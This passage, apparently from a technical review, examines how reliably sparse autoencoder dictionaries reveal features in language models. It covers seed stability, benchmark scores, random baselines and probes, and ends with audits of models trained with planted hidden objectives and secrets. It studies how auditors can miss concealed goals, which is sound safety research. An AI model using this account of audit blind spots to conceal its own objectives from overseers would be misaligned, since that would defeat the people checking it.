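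In a control experiment, the team trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for these latents could still score highly on the usual detection test, but the share of stable latents collapsed. Retraining with new seeds therefore revealed a failure that the label scores did not reveal.

### Do the unstable latents matter?

The T-Tech team tested how much each group contributes by deleting latents and measuring the damage. Unstable latents were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, deleting the stable latents harmed the reconstruction much more than deleting the unstable ones, which barely changed it. The result was similar when the team put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Stable latents therefore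 carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

The labels of the two groups also differ. Among latents whose labels scored above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar phrases. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group from its label alone in 88 of 100 cases.

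So seed differences may matter less than the raw overlap suggests. Two dictionaries that share only 30% of their latents could still agree on most of what the model uses on ordinary text, and an auditor whose dictionary lacked the latent for "Tor" would seldom need it.

But these tests may understate the importance of the latents an auditor is looking for, because both measures of damage are averages over ordinary web text. If a latent is active on one token in a million, and deleting it raises the prediction loss on that token by 5, which is a huge amount, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. The team also deleted latents in random groups, where one important latent would be hard to notice. They did not single out latents for deception or any other safety topic.

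The data show that unstable latents, as a group, contribute less on ordinary text, and that their lower frequency does not fully explain this. We can't tell from this whether a latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour would be stable. To test that, researchers could implant a known behaviour in a model, train many dictionaries on the model, and count how many contain a latent for the behaviour.

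When an unstable latent fails to recur in another SAE, that SAE may still capture its information. The T-Tech team found that the unstable latents of different SAEs cover much the same *subspace*, the set of directions that combinations of them can produce. The SAEs seem to divide one region of the activation space in different ways.

The team reproduced this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the eighty almost perfectly. The latents for the twenty in the plane recurred across seeds only about a quarter of the time and often matched the true features poorly, although the SAEs covered the plane itself fairly consistently.

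This is partly reassuring, because a dictionary that lacks a latent found in a colleague's may hold the same information in other latents nearby. But the twenty features were real, and the SAEs mostly failed to give each one its own latent. Training more seeds would mostly produce other arbitrary ways of dividing the plane. The team partly recovered the true directions by subtracting the stable latents from selected activations and clustering what was left, but they had to know the number of features in advance. They also caution that some unstable latents in real models may arise in other ways.

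### The wrong width or L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows with artificial activations that an SAE's L0 affects what its latents mean. The activations contained five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature.

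A larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, shows why. With L0 set to 5, the correct dictionary had an average squared error of 4.88 and a trained one with mixed-up latents had 2.73, so training led to the mixed-up one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, some small change to the correct dictionary always lowers the error. Training will therefore tend to move away from the correct dictionary whatever the starting weights, and dictionaries trained from new seeds will share the mistake. An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but in their test many latents stayed correct.

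An auditor who compares dictionaries with different L0 values needs some way to choose between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average similarity between all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions, ignoring sign:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

Latents that contain pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, which raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. With artificial activations, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers' method selected the same L0 at which small sets of latents best detected known concepts. The researchers conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

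If they are right, optimising for stability between seeds is risky. In the T-Tech team's TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 11.8% to 5.3% as the number of active latents dropped from 80 to 32. Nobody knows the true L0 for GPT-2, so 32 may be a good choice. But a developer who picked L0 only for agreement between seeds could end up with latents that mix features in the same way every time.

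Limited width also causes omissions, such as the missing latent for "make sure" in Leask and colleagues' stitching experiments. A second dictionary of the same width might have that latent but would probably have to leave out something else. Wider dictionaries tend to merge features into combinations, so an auditor would do better to use a wide dictionary alongside the narrow one than to replace it.

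### The training text

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gives a clear example of an omission caused by the training text. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using the same settings, 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens for each. One was trained on the Pile, which is mostly general text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

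Earlier research had shown that chat models represent refusal largely along one direction, which researchers can calculate by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. A good dictionary should find this direction, so Kissane and colleagues measured how many latents each SAE needed to reconstruct it. One latent from the chat SAE reconstructed it better than 32 from the Pile SAE. The Pile latents that contributed most did not look related to refusal, and one of them was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

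This problem was hard to see from variance explained, an ordinary quality score, which on chat text was 75% for the Pile SAE and 81% for the chat SAE. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the SAE to dedicate a latent to them. The training text also mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

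The comparison used only one SAE per dataset, so chance could explain part of the gap. It probably does not explain most of it, because these were ReLU SAEs, which had almost no unstable latents in the T-Tech tests, though those tests used a different model. An auditor who trained ten more SAEs on the Pile would likely have found the same gap with each one.

### The loss

Absorption lowers the loss, so every SAE trained with that loss has a reason to learn it, whatever its seed and whatever text it sees. Comparing seeds may not even reveal that some dictionaries have the problem and others don't. In the tax-law example, the faithful dictionary has the directions $g$ and $s$, and the absorbing one has $g$ and $g + s$. The two law latents match perfectly. The two tax-law latents have a similarity of

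$$\cos(s,\; g+s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.707$$

which also passes the usual threshold of 0.7. By this test the two dictionaries are the same, although one law latent responds to tax law and the other does not. The test looks only at decoder directions, and the fault is in the encoder.

A different loss can help, as Matryoshka SAEs and C²R did in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but a method that doesn't use latents can reveal more. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests whether latents from Gemma 2 SAEs show that the model recognises which questions it can answer. Probes on the residual stream did better than the latents on the kinds of question the probes were trained on, and the latents worked inconsistently on new kinds. So at least some of the information was in the activations but not in any convenient latent.

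### What do combined dictionaries recover?

If separate dictionaries have different gaps, auditors might use several together. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two ways of combining eight SAEs. In *naive bagging*, the SAEs differ only in their seeds, and the combined reconstruction is the average of all eight. In *boosting*, each new SAE trains on the residual that the earlier ones left, and the reconstructions add up. They compared both with a single larger SAE that had as many latents as the eight together. The figures are the share of variance explained:

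| Model | One larger SAE | Eight seeds (bagging) | Eight SAEs on residuals (boosting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L, a one-layer model | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |

The settings were chosen so that a single small SAE would explain about 90% of the variance. On two of the three models, adding seven SAEs trained from different seeds recovered little of the variance the first had missed, and a single larger SAE recovered more. Training on the residual recovered most of the missing variance on all three models.

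More variance is useful to an auditor only if the latents are also better. Gadgil and colleagues tested this by choosing the single latent that best detected a concept, such as whether a review was positive. On Pythia 70M, bagging reached 63.1% accuracy on Amazon reviews, and the larger SAE reached 60.0%. Across four tasks, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Boosting did better when they allowed two latents per concept, perhaps because its later SAEs learn narrower features.

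Bagging also made interventions less effective. Gadgil and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions by deleting the 20 latents most related to gender. Bagging did worse than the larger SAE on all four pairs of professions, and boosting did better, though every method removed only a little of the bias. Bagging probably did worse because its eight seeds produce many near-copies of the same latent. An auditor who turns off one copy and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect.

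*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a way to avoid such copies. The team pooled latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, and its average label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. A dictionary made from the least stable latents did worse than a randomly initialised one given the same brief training. Pooling gives auditors a more reproducible reference, but it removes the latents that recur least, which may include one that responds to the behaviour they are looking for.

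All of these combinations used SAEs of one design, trained on one body of text. They show what extra seeds and capacity can recover, but not whether combining SAEs would fill gaps caused by the training text or the loss.

### Different names, common origin

Auditors who want a second dictionary will often take a published one instead of training their own, but dictionaries with different names may not be independent. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for chat models by fine-tuning the SAEs for the matching base models on Gemma's own replies to prompts from two public chat datasets. This made training faster and lets auditors compare a chat dictionary directly with its base version. But if both lack a latent for some property, the chat dictionary may lack it only because the base dictionary did.

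The *crosscoders*, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once, have a similar history. McDougall and colleagues initialized theirs with latents from the single-layer SAEs, working from early layers to later ones and skipping latents that resembled one they had already chosen. During training, the decoder directions' average similarity to their starting directions fell but stayed fairly high, which they take as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations of what the crosscoder needed. This similarity also means that a crosscoder is weak support for a finding from the SAEs used to initialize it.

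Further training can repair some inherited gaps. Training on chat text can teach an SAE features that ordinary text lacks, as in Kissane and colleagues' experiment. Other faults may persist. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE with too low an L0 and then raised it to the correct value, many latents were still wrong at the end of training. The SAE did recover when they started with too high an L0 and lowered it.

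When an auditor finds no sign of a hidden goal in a base SAE, a chat SAE and a crosscoder, all three dictionaries come from the same original one. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three dictionaries trained from scratch, though nobody seems to have measured how much weaker.

The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 give auditors a limited way to test whether a result is due to chance. For the residual-stream SAEs, the seeds cover one of the twelve combinations of width and L0 at each of the four selected layers. McDougall and colleagues also provide extra seeds for transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries, again for one combination each.

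With these seeds, an auditor can check whether a latent behind a verdict recurs when only the random start changes. A latent that appears in none of the other seeds is a poor basis for a claim about how the model works. The auditor can also estimate how much the dictionaries overlap at that setting. A few seeds give only a rough answer. With four extra seeds, for example, a latent that recurs half the time would appear in all four about 6% of the time. Auditors who compare seeds of a crosscoder should also check whether the seeds all started from the same single-layer SAEs, because that alone would produce some agreement.

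The seeds give little evidence about the other eleven combinations, because stability can change sharply with width, as it did on Pythia. Comparing seeds also can't reveal a feature that was missing from the training text or that the loss favored leaving out in every run. In the abstract on ICML's website, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The experiment on an untrained GPT-2 supports its use as a null check, a test of whether a latent could be an accident of training. The evidence doesn't establish that it works as a faithfulness filter, because recurrence across seeds is evidence against chance but not against an error built into the method. For example, a law latent that doesn't activate on tax law could recur in all 96 dictionaries and count as perfectly stable.

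## How can a dictionary be checked against something other than itself?

Retraining a dictionary with new seeds only lets researchers compare it with others of the same kind. To check whether it is right, they need outside evidence, such as artificial data with known features, a classifier applied to the raw activations, or a model in which they planted a hidden goal. Most of the standard quality scores for SAEs appear to provide such evidence, since they compare latents with labelled texts or with the model's output, but Chanin audited six of the standard scores and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

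### Do the usual scores measure quality?

All six scores come from SAEBench:

- *Sparse probing* picks the few latents that best separate texts about some concept, such as a profession, from other texts. The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that sorts new texts using only those latents.
- *sae-probes* does the same with 113 datasets instead of five, and tunes the classifier more carefully.
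- The *label test* has a language model predict from a latent's label which texts activate it.
- *RAVEL* changes latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man. The score is the share of the bias that disappears after deleting the latents most closely linked to gender.
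- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether the other professions are still recognisable.

Chanin tested the scores in three ways. He made five repeat runs on one canonical Gemma Scope dictionary. He also trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training, since a useful score should rise as the SAE improves. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations and checked whether each score ranked them in the right order.

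The artificial activations come from SynthSAEBench-16k, which stands in for a language model and has 16,384 features, each a random direction. Some 128 trees contain 10,880 of these features, and within a tree a specific feature can be present only if its more general parent is, just as a text about tax law is always about law. A few features are common and most are rare. Each activation is a weighted sum of the features present plus a constant offset, and the SAE receives only this total. Chanin had the full list of features, so he could measure how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones and how well each latent's activity coincided with the presence of its feature.

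In the table, the spread is the standard deviation over the five runs as a percentage of the average score. The last column is the rank correlation between each score and the true quality of the directions. It is 1 if the score ranks the SAEs in the correct order and −1 if it ranks them in reverse.

| Score | Spread over five runs | As training continues | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
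| Sparse probing, one latent | 1.2% (0.2% for sae-probes) | Rises | +0.48 to +0.70 |
| Label test | 0.5% | Rises | Could not be tested |
| RAVEL | 0.2% | Rises | Could not be tested |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 4.4% | Falls for two of four SAEs | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 6.2% | Falls for all four | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 39% | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 2.8% | Falls for all four | +0.60 |

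In these tests, a metric could be repeatable without being correct. With 500 deletions, SCR varied by only about 6% between runs, but it tended to give better dictionaries lower scores. At its standard setting of 10 deletions, it ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP with 500 deletions varied by less than 3%, yet two laboratories that used it would agree that training had made their SAE worse. TPP's positive correlation with the truth is also poor evidence that it is valid, because the correlation was even stronger (+0.71) for features too rare for these SAEs to have learned.

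Sparse probing did best among the scores that Chanin could check, but it has two weaknesses. When the classifier could use 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score is also a poor measure of when latents are active, and its correlation with the accuracy of their activity was −0.22 in the same test. The classifier sets its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that is active too often isn't penalized. An auditor who treats any activity as a sign of the feature would get false positives from that latent.

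Small differences between scores often don't show that one dictionary is better than another. Chanin calculates that two SAEs scored once each should differ by at least 0.016 on the label test before anyone concludes that one is better. The label scores in Jin and colleagues' comparison of training methods differed by 0.001. In another experiment, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. A developer who uses benchmark scores to pick a reference dictionary from several similar candidates may be choosing at random.

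Like the label test, RAVEL has no version for artificial activations, because there is no language model to intervene on. Being unable to check the label test this way matters more, because auditors rely so heavily on labels. Chanin found one fault that the label test can't detect. He shuffled the decoder directions of another canonical Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had the wrong direction. The label score stayed at 0.790 and the sparse probing score barely moved, from 0.858 to 0.857, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An auditor who turned up a well-labelled latent in this dictionary would be adding something unrelated to the label.

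The label test therefore checks only the encoder, and the seed comparisons checked mainly, and in some cases only, the decoder, so a dictionary needs both kinds of check.

Results on artificial data may not carry over to a real model. When Chanin changed how often the features occurred or how much their strengths varied, the correlation between SCR and the truth ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 among the trained SAEs. Each of these tests used only five SAEs, so some of this variation is probably due to chance. Failure on such simple data is a reason to doubt a score, but passing is weaker evidence that the score works on a language model.

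### Comparing a dictionary with random ones

A label score of 0.790 is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless dictionary would score. Chanin gave an SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold to keep the same L0. This random SAE scored 0.694 on the label test and 0.744 on sparse probing, and someone could easily mistake those scores for those of a weak but working dictionary.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder comparison. They trained SAEs in the ordinary way, except that they held one part at or near its random starting values:

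- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the vectors that determine when latents are active stay random, while the thresholds and decoder directions are learned.

The results below are averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Causal editing" refers to the RAVEL test.

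| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On the label test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, but this depends on choosing the best baseline for each score, because no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two were equal.

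The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A minimum similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 to an initially unrelated real feature. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31. Under this stricter limit, causal editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637, so the looser limit explains some, but not most, of the baseline's success.

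Chanin's shuffling experiment helps explain the high label score. The label test depends only on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder, so it should do well. The frozen encoder is a fairer test of the labels, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The label test can therefore distinguish learned patterns of activity from random ones on average. But with that many random latents scoring above 0.7, such a score alone is not enough reason for an auditor to trust a label.

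Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tasks, so the SAE with a random encoder achieved about three fifths of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The same can happen to an auditor who searches 73,728 latents for the one most closely linked to deception, since some latent will always rank first. Running the same search on a random dictionary would show how strong a link chance alone can produce. Training one of these baselines took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

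A random baseline tests the dictionary as a whole and can't show which latents are wrong or what is missing. A dictionary could score well above every baseline and still have a law latent that doesn't activate on tax law.

Korznikov and colleagues studied omissions in a separate experiment on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the correct L0 and 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. When the features' frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Rare features can therefore be missing even when the dictionary is wide enough. TopK's advantage may be specific to artificial data, because on real activations, partly random versions came as close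 to the trained SAE for TopK as for the other types.

### Does the latent respond, and does changing it matter?

Interventions test individual latents and can reveal faults that a comparison of directions misses. But a successful intervention does not by itself prove that a dictionary has learned real features, as the editing scores above show.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran such tests on a small artificial model that compresses 32 features into eight numbers and then tries to rebuild them. The model represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each on the eight numbers. One had four latents active at a time and worked well, and the other had 13 and was deliberately poor. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring its sign, and counted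 the feature as found if the similarity was at least 0.90. Each pair then went through three tests:

1. Run 500 inputs that contain only that feature, and record how often the latent is active.
2. Delete the latent, and compare the effect on that feature in the model's output with the effect on the others.
3. Turn the latent up on inputs without the feature, and see whether the feature appears in the output.

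The result of the deletion test is a ratio:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target feature's output}}{\text{average size of the change in the other features' outputs}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the deletion damaged everything about equally. The median ratio was 134 for the good SAE and 68 for the poor one, so most of the matched latents had the effects their directions suggested.

Bal calls a latent *causally inert* if it is never active when its feature is present. In the good SAE, all 22 features counted as found, but two of their latents were inert despite similarities above 0.999. In the poor SAE, 18 features counted as found, and three of their latents were inert.

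The abstract gives a much higher figure, that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 mark were inert. This comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE, in which 17 of the 22 best matches were inert, but Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the mark. The lower counts come from a rerun with settings that make the results exactly repeatable. Only about a tenth of the features in the poor SAE passed the mark in the earlier run, compared with 18 of 22 in the rerun. The experiment shows that a nearly perfect match can be inert, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often this happens.

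In the good SAE, the cause is that the model had stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE used one latent for both. Since the SAE's latents can take only positive values, this one was active every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. It counted as a match for feature 8 only because Bal ignored the sign. Keeping the sign, as Paulo and Belrose do when they compare seeds, would have avoided this false match. Inert latents of this kind are therefore a weaker objection to the seed studies than to benchmarks that ignore sign.

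In the third test, turning the same latent in the negative direction raised feature 8 in the output by 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average. The latent was therefore very effective at producing feature 8, even though it was useless for detecting it. Bal's result shows that an auditor who turns a latent up and sees the expected behaviour can't conclude that the feature is absent from prompts where the latent is inactive. To draw that conclusion, the auditor also needs to check that the latent is active on inputs where the feature is known to be present.

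Bal also applied the method to a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, Bal used eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that didn't. Concept directions estimated from so few prompts are rough, so Bal lowered the required similarity to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the latent matched to one of them was inert. With one case in seven, the true rate of inert matches could be anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%. One latent was the nearest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that the nearest match is often not meaningful.

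Checking whether a latent is active takes only one pass of the encoder over suitable texts, so auditors could check every latent they used to reach a verdict. If they ran texts about tax law through the dictionary with absorption, they would see that the law latent did not activate. But they would have to think of including tax law, and they could not run the check on a feature that has no latent.

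### Classifiers that read the raw activations

A probe trained on the raw activations can detect a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. The probe can use everything in the activation, including the residual, and it doesn't depend on the dictionary's labels. If a probe detects a concept that the latents miss, the dictionary has lost information that the model had.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the ordinary probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents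 whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether the dictionary would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the best ordinary probe using validation data and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with the SAE probes added to the choices. Training many SAE probes and just reporting the best one would have favoured the SAEs. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

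With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average result. Adding them did not improve the average when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on new kinds of text.

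A probing task can expose a latent that is narrower than its label. In one task, which was to recognise whether a text contained the phrase "living room", the dictionary had a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms". The latent's AUC was 0.99 on English text. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Every auditor who used the label to search French conversations would miss the same mentions.

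Labelled examples can expose wrong labels too. Another latent distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it.

Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which SAE probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, though the ordinary probes there read only one token. To see how much this matters, Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes combine latents from every token, while the ordinary probes still read only the last one. SAE probes then won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, that share fell to 8.7%, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

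*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* also found that ordinary probes did better on familiar kinds of question. The 113-task test cast doubt on the usefulness of dictionaries, but SAEBench has since adopted a version of it, called sae-probes, to compare them. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six scores he audited.

Probes also have faults, because they learn whatever separates the examples. One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ordinary probe on other text, it was also most active on punctuation. A probe for deception could go wrong in the same way if its deceptive examples were longer or more formal than the honest ones.

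The labels in the data can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a grammar dataset, and the majority disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, a single latent that responded to ungrammatical text did better than the ordinary probe, which had learned some of the errors. A dictionary trained without labels can therefore sometimes be used to correct the labels it is checked against.

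An auditor can train a probe only for a concept they can name and give examples of. Probes therefore suit specific questions, such as whether the model represents the user's gender. They don't help with goals that nobody has thought of, and searching for such goals is the main reason to use a dictionary. A probe also shows only that the activation contains the information, not that the model uses it. The auditor still needs an intervention or a behavioural test to link the information to the model's behaviour.

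### Models with planted objectives

The checks so far test scores, latents or concepts, while a planted-objective test checks the auditors' verdict. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal or secret and confirms that the model behaves accordingly. Auditors who don't know what was planted then try to find it. Examples of such models are the one that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hide its knowledge of the user's gender and the 56 AuditBench models.

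To learn what the dictionary contributes, researchers need auditors who work without it. An auditor with no tools who guesses the gender will be right about half the time. AuditBench allows ten predictions, so a list of common suspicions might include the right answer by luck. A 60% success rate with a dictionary therefore means little until someone measures the rate for the same auditor, with the same prompts and time, using only the model's answers or other tools.

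Even 56 models can leave this comparison uncertain. Suppose an auditor finds the planted behaviour in 30 of them without the dictionary and in 36 with it. The dictionary might have helped on ten models and misled the auditor on four. If the dictionary made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would still happen about 18% of the time. The four failures are worth studying individually because they could reveal a wrong label or a latent that didn't activate.

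Planted objectives can also be used to estimate the probability that the shared dictionary hides a property from every auditor. Agreement between auditors could not provide this estimate, and the earlier worked example used an assumed value of 0.20. Suppose five auditors with the same dictionary examine all 56 models and all five miss the behaviour in 11 of them. The estimated rate of joint misses is then 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 32%. If 10% of models have the property, as in that example, the probability that a model has it despite five verdicts of "absent" would be between 1.2% and 3.4%. The true uncertainty is larger if several models share a behaviour, because one gap in the dictionary could then cause several misses.

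When all five auditors miss a behaviour, the dictionary may be at fault, or the auditors may have chosen poor prompts. Researchers can investigate by giving the same 11 models to auditors who use probes or read only the models' answers. If those auditors find the behaviour in six of the models, the evidence was available and the first group's method failed to reveal it. Researchers can then run the prompts that exposed the behaviour through the dictionary to see whether any relevant latent activates.

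These estimates apply to planted behaviours, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find. Training on a narrow set of examples may leave an unusually strong and uniform trace, while a goal that emerged gradually over a long training run could be spread across many weak features. The designers also choose behaviours that they can describe, so a label or a prompt is more likely to capture them. Both differences would make an audit look better than it is.

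The bias can also go the other way. A dictionary trained on the original model could not have learned features that the planting created, but it could have learned a latent for a goal the model already had. Researchers could separate these effects by training a second dictionary after the planting and giving each dictionary to a comparable group of auditors. If the auditors with the new dictionary succeeded much more often, the old one's age would be a large part of the problem. If both groups missed the same models, the cause would more likely be something the dictionaries had in common, or the auditors' own methods.

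## Can auditors keep a common dictionary and still look outside it?

Sharing a dictionary would be less risky if auditors also examined the residual, the part of a model's activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Wu and Che propose training one dictionary, the *atlas*, on several models at once and keeping it fixed. For each new model, they then train a small second dictionary on the residual.

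### Building the atlas and attaching a new model

The atlas starts from a panel of $k$ models that researchers have already studied. All of them process the same text, and a single encoder combines their activations into one list of latent values:

$$z_A(x) = E_A\big(h_1(x), \dots, h_k(x)\big)$$

Each panel model has its own decoder, $D_i$, which rebuilds that model's activation as $D_i z_A$. A latent therefore has one value per token for the whole panel but a separate direction in each model. Training keeps only the largest latent values across each batch and minimises

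$$\text{FVU}(h_1, D_1 z_A) + \dots + \text{FVU}(h_k, D_k z_A), \qquad \text{FVU}(h, \hat h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than always predicting the average.

Researchers then label the latents and freeze the atlas. To attach a new model with activations $h_\star$, they run it and the panel on the same ordinary text and fit one new decoder, $D_\star$, that makes $\text{FVU}(h_\star, D_\star z_A)$ small. This is a linear regression, which is far cheaper than training a dictionary. The residual is

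$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z_A$$

and a second SAE learns to reconstruct $r_\star$ from a few active latents of its own.

The new model gets a decoder but no encoder, so only the text and the panel determine which atlas latents are active. For a given text, the atlas returns the same list whichever new model is under audit, and an active latent is no evidence about that model by itself. The evidence comes from the decoder. If $d_{\star,j}$ is the column of $D_\star$ for latent $j$, Wu and Che measure the latent's support in the new model as

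$$a_{\star,j} = \log \frac{\lVert d_{\star,j}\rVert_2}{\text{median column length}}$$

Each atlas latent keeps the same number, label and example texts from audit to audit, and the same support in the panel models. Two auditors who attach different models to one atlas can therefore compare the models latent by latent. The residual latents have no existing labels, so auditors have to describe and test them from scratch in each audit.

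The atlas labels describe the panel, so auditors need evidence that they also fit the new model. Wu and Che provide some evidence for refusal. They found atlas latents that distinguish refusing from complying, and added the matching directions to two models that were not used to train the atlas. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in one model and from 74% to 98% in the other, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

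### Three planted objectives in two models

Wu and Che used five chat models of 7–9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained two atlases of 65,536 latents, each on four of the five models. Atlas A leaves out Mistral and Atlas B leaves out Qwen, so the missing model can serve as a new one for each atlas.

They then gave Mistral and Qwen three hidden objectives, one at a time, each through a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. The objectives were promoting a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. After fitting a new decoder on neutral text, they collected transcripts in which the model pursued the objective and control transcripts in which it didn't. They trained a residual dictionary of 4,096 latents on both sets and ranked the latents by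 how much more active they were on the objective transcripts than on the controls.

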